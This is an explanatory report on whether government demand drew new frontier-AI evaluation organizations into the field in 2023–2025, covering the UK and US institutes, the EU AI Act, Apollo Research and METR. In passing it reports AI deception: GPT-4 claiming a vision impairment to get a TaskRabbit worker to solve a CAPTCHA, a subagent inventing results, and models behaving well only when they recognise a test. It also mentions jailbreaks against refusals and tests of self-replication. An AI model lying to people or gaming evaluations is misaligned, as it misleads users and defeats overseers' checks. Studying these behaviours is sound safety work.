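# Government demand for outside evaluators of frontier AI models, and whether it drew new organizations into the work, 2023–2025

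## Outside evaluators and the governments that came to need them

An outside evaluator of frontier AI is an organization that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, or builds the tests, and is neither the developer of those models nor a part of government. Some are small research non-profits, and others are cybersecurity or data companies that added this work to an existing business. In 2023 there were few of either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the British ministry responsible for AI, wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only a small number of private organizations were testing the most advanced systems. Most testing took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

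Governments had little capacity to evaluate frontier models themselves. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived at DSIT in June 2023 to chair its new AI taskforce, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". He mainly meant the government itself, with outside help, and British officials still use "third party" in that broad sense. A narrower sense that excludes state testers is more useful for studying what governments buy from others.

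### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it will do if someone bypasses its safeguards. The simplest kind is a set of questions. In October 2026 Scale AI, a US data and testing company, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on procedures with both harmless and dangerous uses. For example, a question might ask how to synthesize a protein, where the same steps could produce a harmless material or a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered anyway.

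Question sets are quick to run because a second model can grade the answers against a rubric that experts wrote, but they differ somewhat from real use. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

An agent task comes closer to real use. The evaluator gives the model software tools and a goal, and the model works through many steps without help. The UK institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these exercises by checking whether the model found the text. In 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks set at apprentice level, but by 2025 they completed about half, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*.

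Measuring how much a model helps a novice requires human subjects. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others with existing tools such as internet search, and the researchers compare the results. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. Such studies are slow and too expensive to repeat in every field, but they show what level of capability should cause concern, and evaluators can then use cheaper tests to track whether models are reaching it. Practice is still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the US institute, has announced that the institute is taking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until February 2027.

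Finally, evaluators try to bypass a model's safeguards. In April 2024 the UK institute tested several publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, worked (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024).

The UK institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while full expert attacks and uplift studies can take several weeks. The slower work needs chemists, biologists and professional hackers as well as programmers, and few governments have them to spare. The institute considers the science too immature for any of these evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

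### Three jobs that share a name

People use "third-party evaluation" for three different jobs: building tests, running them on a model, and judging a developer's safety claims.

Building tests means writing questions and grading rubrics and designing agent tasks. It requires subject experts, and builders can do most of it without access to an unreleased model.

Evaluators need access to the models, often before release and under strict secrecy. Besides the version customers will use, the UK institute asks for a version trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch off safeguards, and the means to train the model further, because without these a tester may underestimate what the model can do. Before either institute existed, ARC Evals, a non-profit now known as METR, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, to test unreleased models for "autonomous replication and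 adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep going without human help.

Judging a developer's safety claims is closer to auditing. The evaluator examines the company's evidence and says whether it supports the claim that a model is safe enough to release. To do this, the evaluator needs access to internal results and enough independence for outsiders to believe the verdict.

A government may buy tests and do the rest of the evaluation itself. DualChem shows this division of labour, though it came from a joint research agreement and not a purchase. The US institute chose chemistry as the subject and Scale built the benchmark. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis". In 2023 DSIT gave a practical reason for governments to keep such work, arguing that only they could run evaluations on national security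 matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also said that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The British plans offered much more encouragement to founders who hoped to sell question sets than to those who hoped to sell safety verdicts.

### The institutes, the law and the changes of name

Both national institutes have changed their names, the British one more than once before it settled. The main dates are these:

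- April 2023: the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, as Computer Weekly reported. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced its first outside partners.
- November 2023: the UK government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while the taskforce's work on public-sector uses of AI stayed in DSIT, according to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. In the same month the White House announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, following an executive order by President Biden.
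- August 2024: the EU AI Act entered into force. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied a year later, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.
- February 2025: the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, and the government said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.
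- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a role as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.
- July 2026: the UK government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).
- September 2026: President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as reported by Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

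Accounts differ on how much the British change of 2025 altered. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute had stopped watching societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control. He was largely right about societal risks, since the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explicitly ruled out work on bias, but he seems to have been wrong about loss of control. Ten days after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Outside evaluators who tested for bias therefore lost a likely customer, while those who tested for loss of control probably did not.

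The American change of 2025 shifted the institute's focus towards industry and national security. Its present remit, according to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assessments of rival countries' systems, and voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. The page keeps the 2025 wording about industry's point of contact, which suggests that the institute's work changed less than its vocabulary when it was renamed in 2026.

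The two institutes differ more in funding than in remit. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The UK institute has spent heavily on its own staff. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and over a hundred technical experts by October 2026, so it now depends less on outsiders for basic competence than the taskforce did.

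### How a government creates demand

The clearest form of demand is paying demand, which is money a buyer commits by contract or grant. According to Vigilance Security Magazine, the UK taskforce signed contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI in October 2023. Official counts of "partners" are a poor measure of paying demand because a partner need not be a supplier. Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partners by the end of October, and the AI Safety Institute later gave 22. One of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on the governance of new technology, became a partner by sending two of its co-founders on secondment.

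Governments also ask for unpaid cooperation. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in 2026. These deals give the institute models to test but give outside evaluators nothing directly. Scale's agreement differs because the partner is an evaluator. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but no funds. The evaluator gets expertise, contacts and a reputation that may help it sell to someone else.

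Rule-made demand arises when a law or code leads developers to spend money on outside evaluation. The EU AI Act is the main case. The government sets the requirement and the developer pays, so the evaluator's customer is the company whose model it tests. This income may be steadier than a research budget, but it is awkward for evaluators whose value depends on their independence.

Expected demand, meaning contracts or rules that founders thought would come and prepared for, is harder to observe. Ministers encourage such expectations when they speak about future law. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), as the UK's AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without an accompanying bill. A founder who believed a similar promise in 2023 could have raised money and hired staff long before any government paid for their work. Evidence of that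 belief would appear in pitches, job advertisements and founders' own accounts, but not in a list of public contracts.

Besides governments, developers also pay outside evaluators to test their own models, although some evaluators accept only free access and computing credits from them. Philanthropic funders such as Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) have made grants for work on AI evaluation, sometimes to organizations with no other large source of income.

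### The question and its two answers

New evaluation organizations appeared throughout 2023–2025, the same years in which the institutes opened and the EU law took effect. One explanation is that government demand drew them in, because the institutes and the prospect of regulation convinced founders they would have a customer. Another is that founders saw an important research problem that few people were working on and would have started anyway, and government money followed because they already knew how to run the tests. Both explanations fit a rise in government activity and in the number of evaluators over the same three years, so deciding between them requires looking at the order of events and the founders' reasons.

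Either account may be right about one stage of an organization's life and wrong about another. To found an organization, a few people must decide to start it and have enough money to begin. They decide based on what they believe at the time, so a contract that arrives two years later cannot have influenced them unless they expected it. ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the UK taskforce announced their partnership in September 2023, so that partnership cannot be the reason ARC Evals exists.

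To survive, a new organization has to find income before its first grant or investment runs out, and a modest contract before then may help it more than a large one later. Growth depends on how large and regular its work is, because an evaluator that employs chemists or security specialists has to pay them even between jobs. A government could therefore have had no part in founding an organization and still be the reason it has fifty staff instead of ten.

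Government activity can also work against outside evaluators. The taskforce hired researchers with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, two non-profits it also named among the organizations it would work with, and it described such people as some of the hardest in the world to hire. In 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its evaluation software, for free, which made it cheaper to start an evaluation company but harder to start one that sold evaluation software. Demand may also go to existing organizations. When the taskforce brought in Trail of Bits, an established cybersecurity consultancy, it added to the supply of testers without a new organization being founded.

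## The case that government demand drew organizations in

Arguments that government demand creates new evaluators often come with a request for more government spending. One example is the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), a think-tank briefing on tools for checking and securing AI systems, written by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The briefing advised the British government to draw up a three-year plan for mandatory assurance standards, put £10 million of the UK institute's budget into seed funding, and spend £50 million on prizes and other payments for reaching technical goals. This advice only makes sense if some capable people would start a company once they could see a customer, and would otherwise do something else.

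The argument can hold even if organizations were founded before any contract was awarded, because expected demand also counts. Early contracts may have proved the first founders right and persuaded other people to follow.

### How demand could create an evaluator

The most direct effect of a contract is to pay salaries. Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, shows why a young evaluator might need a contract. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported that the UK institute had contracted it to build tests of models' ability to deceive, and that its staff had grown from 7 to 15 in about eight months. Its leaders had spent much more time on fundraising than they expected, and some candidates took jobs in industry because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or match their salary expectations.

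A large government contract could have eased both problems, but Apollo's income came from seven philanthropic sources and only two commercial contracts. Apollo did not give the amounts, so it is unclear how much of the growth the UK institute paid for. By December 2024, Apollo Research had commercial income from "governments and frontier AI companies" and had hired five more people, according to its *18-month update* (2024). It was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure donations.

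Having a government client can also make a young organization more credible. Developers and donors find it hard to judge whether a new evaluator is any good, and they may assume that a government has checked. Advai, one of the UK taskforce's first contractors, advertises in its listing with ISG, a technology advisory firm, that it has led AI safety work for the UK institute and the Ministry of Defence. Advai was founded in 2020, before the institute existed, so work for the institute may have helped it sell to others but cannot explain why it was started.

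Apollo Research's history is also consistent with government demand having drawn organizations in. Its *About Apollo* lists a presentation at the UK's AI Safety Summit and advice to the taskforce in 2023, followed by a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 to test its o1 model before release. Apollo does not claim that the 2023 work led to the partnership, and OpenAI could have chosen Apollo because of its published research.

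Scale AI, the testing company that later built the DualChem chemistry benchmark, made the case for outside evaluators when it announced its agreement with the US institute. It argued that without third-party testing, governments would have to build their own infrastructure, "a costly and time-consuming project" that was unlikely to keep up with demand. It proposed that government help design the tests and independent organizations run them. A developer could then test a model once and, if it wished, share the results with institutes in several countries.

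Scale sells testing, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and British experience supports only half of it. After its first year, the AI Safety Institute reported that its staff had spent thousands of hours building tests and had evaluated 16 models, so building in-house was slow but feasible. Yet the AI Safety Institute (2025) still wrote, in a notice for a contract that ran until March 2025, that it needed external evaluations to "massively increase" the number it could run. An institute with many technical staff may buy more tests than one without, because it has people who can use them.

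A rule creates demand differently, since the developer pays. There is some evidence from outside frontier AI that rules create demand. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) cites a study by a forum of UK regulators, which found that British customers increasingly looked to foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when choosing assurance services. A domestic rule would probably influence them more. Evaluators of frontier models would have few customers, because few companies build these models, but those companies can afford expensive testing.

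### Promises that looked like future rules

An expected rule can give founders a reason to start an evaluation organization before the rule takes effect. An evaluator needs trained staff, a record of completed work and a relationship with at least one developer. These take time to acquire, so a founder who waits for the rule may be too late. In 2023 and 2024, developers made several public promises that suggested rules were coming.

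In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test the security of their models internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. At the Bletchley summit in November, leading developers backed a plan for governments to test new models. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including those by third-party evaluators.

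None of these promises obliged a developer to pay an outside evaluator. They mattered to founders mainly as a guide to what a later law might contain. In November 2024 DSIT repeated the British government's intention to place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", and said that the proposals would build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments. Anyone starting an evaluation company in Britain that winter therefore had official grounds for expecting a law. Two years later there was still no such law, so a company that had relied on one for income would have needed other customers.

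### Britain's plan to grow a market

The British government has also tried to increase demand for what it calls "AI assurance", the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. This is much broader than testing frontier models and includes, for example, advising a bank on its internal rules for AI or auditing a recruitment tool for bias. DSIT wanted the sector to grow as cybersecurity assurance had, which it said was worth nearly £4 billion to the UK economy.

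DSIT's 2024 market study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. They comprised:

- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, for which assurance was one business among several
- 84 specialised assurance companies
- 33 firms that used AI and did assurance in-house.

Together they employed about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, of which the specialised companies contributed £0.36 billion. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on goods and services from others. DSIT projected that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035.

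The number of specialised companies is the most useful figure for the demand view. A government study in 2023 found only 17, so the total appeared to rise fivefold in about two years. Some of that increase may come from a more thorough search, and DSIT did not show that government spending caused the rest. It found that most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations.

Very little of this market seems to concern frontier models. DSIT gave no figure for the frontier share but reported that specialised companies sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical firms. Only 35% of the businesses it surveyed were familiar with red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), compared with 98% for risk assessments. DSIT also left non-profits out of its count because they do not provide commercial services. This would have excluded many frontier-model testers,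 so the study cannot show whether their number was rising.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) raised the projection for 2035 to £18.8 billion if the UK removed barriers to AI adoption. It also put the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, which matches neither the 524 nor the 84 in the earlier study. The projections differ so much that a founder could not have relied on either.

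The roadmap's policies mostly concern the quality of supply. DSIT planned a consortium to develop a code of ethics, a description of the skills that assurance work requires, and guidance on what information customers should share with the firms that assess them. It had considered accrediting assurance firms but thought the market was too immature. The only new money for the market was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, aimed at the risks of "high-capability AI systems". DSIT justified the fund by saying that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were "currently weak". This counts against the demand view, since DSIT said it nearly two years after the UK institute opened.

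The fund has been slow to reach new firms. DSIT planned to take the first applications in spring 2026, but *One year on* (2026), a notice from the industry association techUK for a meeting that September, still described the fund as about to open. According to the OECD, the fund will focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy.

Meanwhile DSIT had paid for a new centre. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a procurement notice from January, sets out a contract worth £10.5 million excluding VAT, running from April 2026 to March 2030. The centre is to research ways of evaluating AI, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", and to help companies develop and check new assurance products. DSIT gave the contract to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, without inviting competing bids, citing technical reasons and the lack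 of a reasonable alternative supplier.

NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the innovation fund. The contract and the fund are so close in size that the contract may account for most of the fund, in which case new firms would benefit mainly through whatever NPL passes on. In the programme for its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, scheduled for 10 November 2026, NPL promised news of "future funding and support opportunities". The centre may bring in new evaluators later in the decade, but it came too late to explain those that appeared in 2023–2025, unless their founders had somehow expected it.

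### An appeal for bidders

The European Commission offered more money for frontier testing in 2025, with a tender worth about €9 million. In July, SamuelK (2025) posted *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, urging readers to compete for the tender. He wrote that he worked in EU procurement support and regularly saw AI contracts worth millions go to "the same standard consultants". In his view, these firms won because they understood the paperwork, although most knew little about the risks involved, while AI safety organizations had the expertise but were not applying. He offered these organizations free help with their bids.

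He offered the demand view as practical advice, arguing that the money exists and that qualified organizations should reorganize to get it. However, his guidance on who could bid shows why such money rarely pays for founding a new organization. An organization with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, and one with 15 to 50 might manage alone. He recommended independent bids only for organizations with more than 50 people and more than three years of operation. Every bidder needed at least one significant completed project. Another forum post, *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, similarly describes the clearest route to public grants as open to university employees and people in established safety laboratories.

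SamuelK's complaint that nobody was applying is also evidence against the view he was acting on, that government money draws organizations into evaluation. If it had been doing so since 2023, they should not have needed a volunteer to tell them about a €9 million tender. AI Safety Berlin's *Online Q&A*, a follow-up event with 41 people registered, repeated that many AI safety organizations did not yet seem to apply. Better publicity would help those that did not know about the tender, but some may have known and decided that the paperwork was not worth it.

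### Whose demand Apollo meant

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Until then it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established organization that holds money and signs contracts on a project's behalf. The main reason it gave was a "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, which it thought a non-profit would struggle to meet at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). It had also raised a first round of investment, led by the venture capital firm 50Y.

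This appears to be strong evidence that demand shapes evaluators, but the customers Apollo described were companies. Apollo said it would continue to evaluate models for frontier developers. Its new product, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents, was for firms that build such agents or use them heavily. Apollo did not mention governments as buyers.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, described the same customers. He expected businesses to deploy enormous numbers of AI agents and to want tools for controlling them, and he thought AI safety could become a huge market, as IT security had. In the longer version, he acknowledged that broad demand for monitoring had "not yet been verified in practice".

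Apollo's other statements support the same conclusion. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, so a developer that commissions an evaluation would normally pay for it. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) attributes the decision to open a Washington office to "significantly increased US government interest in our work". The office was to advise on policy, and Apollo did not mention any government contract. The same update ranks evaluations as Apollo's second priority, behind research on how deceptive behaviour arises in models.

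A supporter of the demand view could reply that developers may pay for outside testing because they have promised a government to do so or expect a regulator to ask for it. This is plausible, but Apollo did not say it, and developers have other reasons to test their models, such as avoiding an embarrassing failure after release. The announcement is good evidence of private demand, but only weak evidence that governments created it.

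### Explaining growth without explaining entry

Apollo dates its founding to the end of May 2023, so what it wrote about its market in January 2026 can explain why it wanted to grow, but not why it was founded. Statements like this may also exaggerate, because a company that is raising money wants investors to believe in its market.

The best answer is that founders anticipate demand. Apollo Research says it has publicly discussed becoming a company since its launch in 2023, which is some evidence that its founders expected demand for its work. But this doesn't show which customers they expected, and Apollo's founding announcement described its purpose as a research aim, detecting deception in AI.

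One organization's growth can also give others a reason to enter. Someone who watched Apollo double its staff with the UK institute as a client had better grounds for starting an evaluator in 2024 than Apollo's founders had in 2023. Evidence about the growth of earlier organizations is therefore also relevant to why others entered in 2024 or 2025, though not to why the earliest ones did, since their founders had no example to follow.

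### What the demand view predicts

If government demand drew organizations in, their founding dates should cluster after the events that gave people reason to expect government customers. The main ones are the launch of the UK taskforce in April 2023, the opening of the two institutes that November, and the EU law's entry into force in August 2024. Some organizations might start a year or more before their first contract, but few should start before there was any sign of that demand.

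However, dates alone are weak evidence. The European Commission had proposed an AI law in 2021, so almost any founder in this period could have expected some regulation. Early pitches or job advertisements that named governments or regulated developers as customers would be better evidence.

If government demand drew organizations in, government contracts and fees from developers complying with a rule should make up a substantial share of a typical new evaluator's budget within two or three years. Evaluators that win such work should also grow faster than similar ones that do not, and some should close or change their business when an expected law is not passed. Apollo had seven philanthropic sources of funding in its first year, which fits these predictions poorly. Its later commercial income fits better, but only to the extent that governments paid it or caused developers to pay.

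If government demand drew organizations in, new ones should also choose the kinds of evaluation that governments want to buy. For example, after the UK institute dropped bias from its remit in February 2025, new British evaluators should have favoured cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons.

Bids may be the most informative evidence, because they take time to prepare and show who wanted the money, including those who did not get it. If government demand drew new organizations in, several young evaluators should have bid for each open tender, alone or with partners, and some people should have formed organizations to qualify. If only consultancies and universities bid, demand probably did not have this effect, at least for that tender. Direct awards like NPL's are much less informative, since nobody else could compete.

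## The case that founders came for the research problem

By July 2022, nine months before the British government announced its taskforce, a small Berkeley team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was paying people $50 an hour to find out how close language models were to being able to seize power. ARC is a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The team became ARC Evals and later METR.

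People who think founders came for the research problem regard this team as typical. In their view, founders may have thought a good deal about governments, but would have started even without expecting one to pay them directly or create paid work for them through a rule.

### ARC Evals before the institutes

Beth Barnes, who ran the Berkeley team, had worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) asked for 3 to 10 contractors to play a text-based game in which a model tried to gain money and copy itself. The contractors would simulate the model's surroundings and judge its moves. They would also look for steps that a power-seeking model would have to take but current models could not, and then try to prove themselves wrong. One reader offered to work full-time for a couple of weeks without pay,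 though the team did eventually pay.

The team's hiring notice that September, *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, said the team wanted to understand what the danger from misaligned AI would look like, estimate how far away it was, and create measures that developers could build commitments around. For example, a developer whose model passed a certain capability level might promise not to train a larger one until the developer had met a standard for alignment. The notice did not mention a government customer. By then, ARC reported, the team had found some surprising abilities in existing models and some limitations that kept those models from gaining power.

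In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Barnes (2023) said it should be "someone's job" to check whether a model threatened human survival. By her account, most other groups were building cheap automated tests for early signs of dangerous abilities, while her team wanted to spend months probing a single model to find out whether it was dangerous now. She therefore saw a gap mainly in method, and it may have been smaller than she thought, since a commenter on the hiring notice pointed out that Jose Orallo, a researcher in Valencia, and his lab were interested in the same topics.

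Her talk gave an example of what the slower method could show. The team asked text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, to improve the program that let it use a computer. The model sensibly handed part of the task to a second copy of itself. The second copy searched a file, found nothing, and sent back an invented summary of its results. The model also tended to delete the files on its own server. Barnes concluded that the model could not copy itself and survive. Unlike a score on a question set, the test also let her list the steps at which it failed.

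ARC Evals then tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. Barnes described the procedure in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023. Her team gave the model a task, such as setting up a server to run a copy of itself, watched where it failed, gave it better tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the internet, so a person carried out its browsing commands. The team could not train the model further, so people corrected mistakes that they thought more training would remove. In one test, GPT-4 used a worker from TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

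Barnes had developers in mind as the payers. In her talk, she argued that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model could spend at least a few percent of that on checking it. She hoped to write a good set of standards and sign up friendly developers before policymakers became heavily involved, and then ask governments to make the standards mandatory.

METR was tentative even about this plan, writing on its early website that it was not sure it would set safety standards at all. It later denied having claimed to audit anything and offered to help governments or other auditors run the tests it designed. Founders who had set out to sell audits would probably have wanted to keep that work for themselves.

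### Apollo's argument about deception

Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May 2023, about a month after the British taskforce was announced. The timing is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than it is for ARC Evals, and the founders' reasons matter more. Apollo was worried about models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. It thought many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe involved such deception, and that detecting it would help with many possible remedies. For instance, a developer trying out a new safety technique needs to know whether the model has changed or has only learned to look better.

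In the longer version it posted on a forum, Apollo Research said one team would build behavioural tests, which look at what a model does, and another would work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Apollo expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually have to look inside them, but interpretability was not yet good enough for the most advanced models. Apollo planned to develop the two methods separately and combine them later.

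The behavioural team would look separately for each part of deception, such as whether a model has goals and whether it knows that it is an AI model being tested. Apollo thought this was safer than trying to produce a fully deceptive model. It compared the approach to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but does not know how to build one.

Apollo described its own approach as narrow and deep, and ARC Evals' as broad and less deep. It added that a second team would be worth having even if both did exactly the same work, because their mistakes would be somewhat independent. Apollo therefore saw the gap as partly a shortage of evaluators.

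Two details suggest that income was not the founders' main concern. Apollo wrote that its research could do good even if no developer ever let it audit an advanced model, which a company that depended on audit fees would be unlikely to say. It also told donors, in replies on its Manifund crowdfunding page, *Apollo Research*, that its salaries were between a tenth and a half of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

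The largest early funder, Open Philanthropy, also described the work as research. *Apollo Research* (2023), its notice of a startup grant of about $1.5 million, gives the grant's purpose as studying how to evaluate whether models are aligned and safe, with a focus on deception. The notice mentions plans for research on AI governance but no prospective customers.

### What Apollo expected from regulators

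The same announcement contains the best evidence for the opposing view. Apollo wanted to audit leading developers as an outside party and to give policymakers technical help in drafting audit rules. It presumably expected such rules to come, and rules that require audits create work for auditors. In its 2023 hiring post, Apollo reported that it already had a full-time policy employee, whose job was to help build "an adequate AI auditing ecosystem".

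A reader of Apollo's announcement supposed that audit work would be "very lucrative at some point" and asked why Apollo was a non-profit. Apollo replied that it had not decided. It had listed paid audits as a possible source of income but worried that they would distort its incentives, and said it would ideally be funded by philanthropy or governments.

Apollo Research was more explicit that November. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists the assumptions behind Apollo's plan, the first of which is that regulations will demand external, independent audits. Apollo wrote that if the assumptions were wrong, auditing might be a poor use of talent, or the strategy would have to change significantly.

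This comes close to admitting that the plan depended on government, but Apollo's stated reason was safety. It argued that developers who could choose their own auditors would favour cheap and lenient ones, so regulators should choose instead. An auditor would also need a regulator's authority to stop a dangerous release. A founder who cared only about income might have wanted the same rule, and Apollo acknowledged that auditors have an incentive to lobby for more regulation, whether or not it is good. In comments to NIST after the Bletchley summit, Apollo used the language of business, writing that clear standards could "derisk investments" and help companies plan how to enter markets.

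Expected government demand was therefore part of Apollo's plan within six months of its launch, and probably from the beginning. It is less likely that the founders needed it to start an organization, since they would still have had a research agenda and donors willing to fund it without any prospect of rules. They might, however, have started a research group that didn't aim to audit anyone.

### The papers that described the gap

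*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published in the month that Apollo launched, described the gap for a wider audience. Its 21 authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote that existing tests covered problems such as bias, untruthfulness and toxic language, but very few covered risks of extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

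They proposed two kinds of test. One would look for dangerous capabilities, and they listed nine, including cyberattacks, deception and a model's ability to spread itself. The other would examine whether a model was inclined to use such capabilities harmfully. They expected the second to be harder because evaluators would need assurance about behaviour across a huge range of situations, and because a model that recognized a test might behave well only during the test.

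Shevlane and colleagues also called the supply of outside auditors "under-developed". They advised governments to invest in external evaluation and to require outside audits of highly capable models. Because they described a research gap and also called for government demand, a founder who read the paper in 2023 could have responded to either.

Eight months later, Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) argued that evaluators had begun to build the missing tests, but nobody could say how far to trust the results. Researchers had found that trivial changes to the format of a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so an evaluator who reports that a model cannot do something may have asked in the wrong way. Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to say how much of a model's possible input a test covered, whether repeating the test would give the same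 result, and how likely a bad outcome was in normal use. It hoped the field would develop as aviation had, from early experiments to formal standards backed by statistics.

*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) begins with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars reduced their pollution during laboratory tests but emitted up to 40 times the US limit on the road. A model that can recognize an evaluation presents the same problem, which Apollo's founders had set out to study.

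### Whether founders exaggerated the gap

Most of these statements come from people who were asking for money. Apollo gave the size of its funding shortfall in its announcement, and in its call for a science of evaluations it asked NIST, the AI safety institutes and developers to pay for such research. An applicant who says a problem is important and neglected is more likely to get a grant than one who says others are already handling it. Founders also had reason to play down any commercial hopes, since they were writing for donors who might distrust profit. When Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a company, it cited growing market demand.

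The paper by Shevlane and colleagues is not fully independent support, because Barnes reported to one of its authors, Paul Christiano, at ARC, and the acknowledgements thank her. Some established researchers thought the newcomers were overlooking earlier work. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter from an existing group of evaluation researchers, welcomed Apollo's call but raised the issue of "reinventing the wheel".

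Even so, the research gap was probably real. The UK institute, which was publicly funded and did not need donations, called evaluations "a new science" after its first year of doing them. In March 2025, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* still found that benchmarks and audits did not form an adequate system for assessing AI. The founders' motives may have been mixed, but money was probably not the main one, since people with their skills could have earned far more at a developer than at a non-profit with less than a year's funding.

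### Whether policy created the gap

A subtler objection is that founders may have noticed the gap only because policymakers were interested in it. Many questions about AI have few people working on them, and most never attract a new organization. Apollo's description of a mature science of evaluation supports this, since it defines maturity partly as being "ready for law" and lists questions that a court or regulator would ask. One commenter on the forum version, *We need a science of evals*, warned that readers could take it as a search for numbers that would impress "serious people", when the real problem was that nobody could predict what models would do. One of the authors replied that the post would have done more harm than good if readers took that away, and that the aim was to understand models better, with policy drawing on the results.

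Researchers already in the field were also responding to policy. The *2023 July “AI Evaluation” Digest* (2023), the first issue of the same group's newsletter, cited regulation and policymaking, along with technical research, as reasons for starting the newsletter. It also listed Apollo among the month's news.

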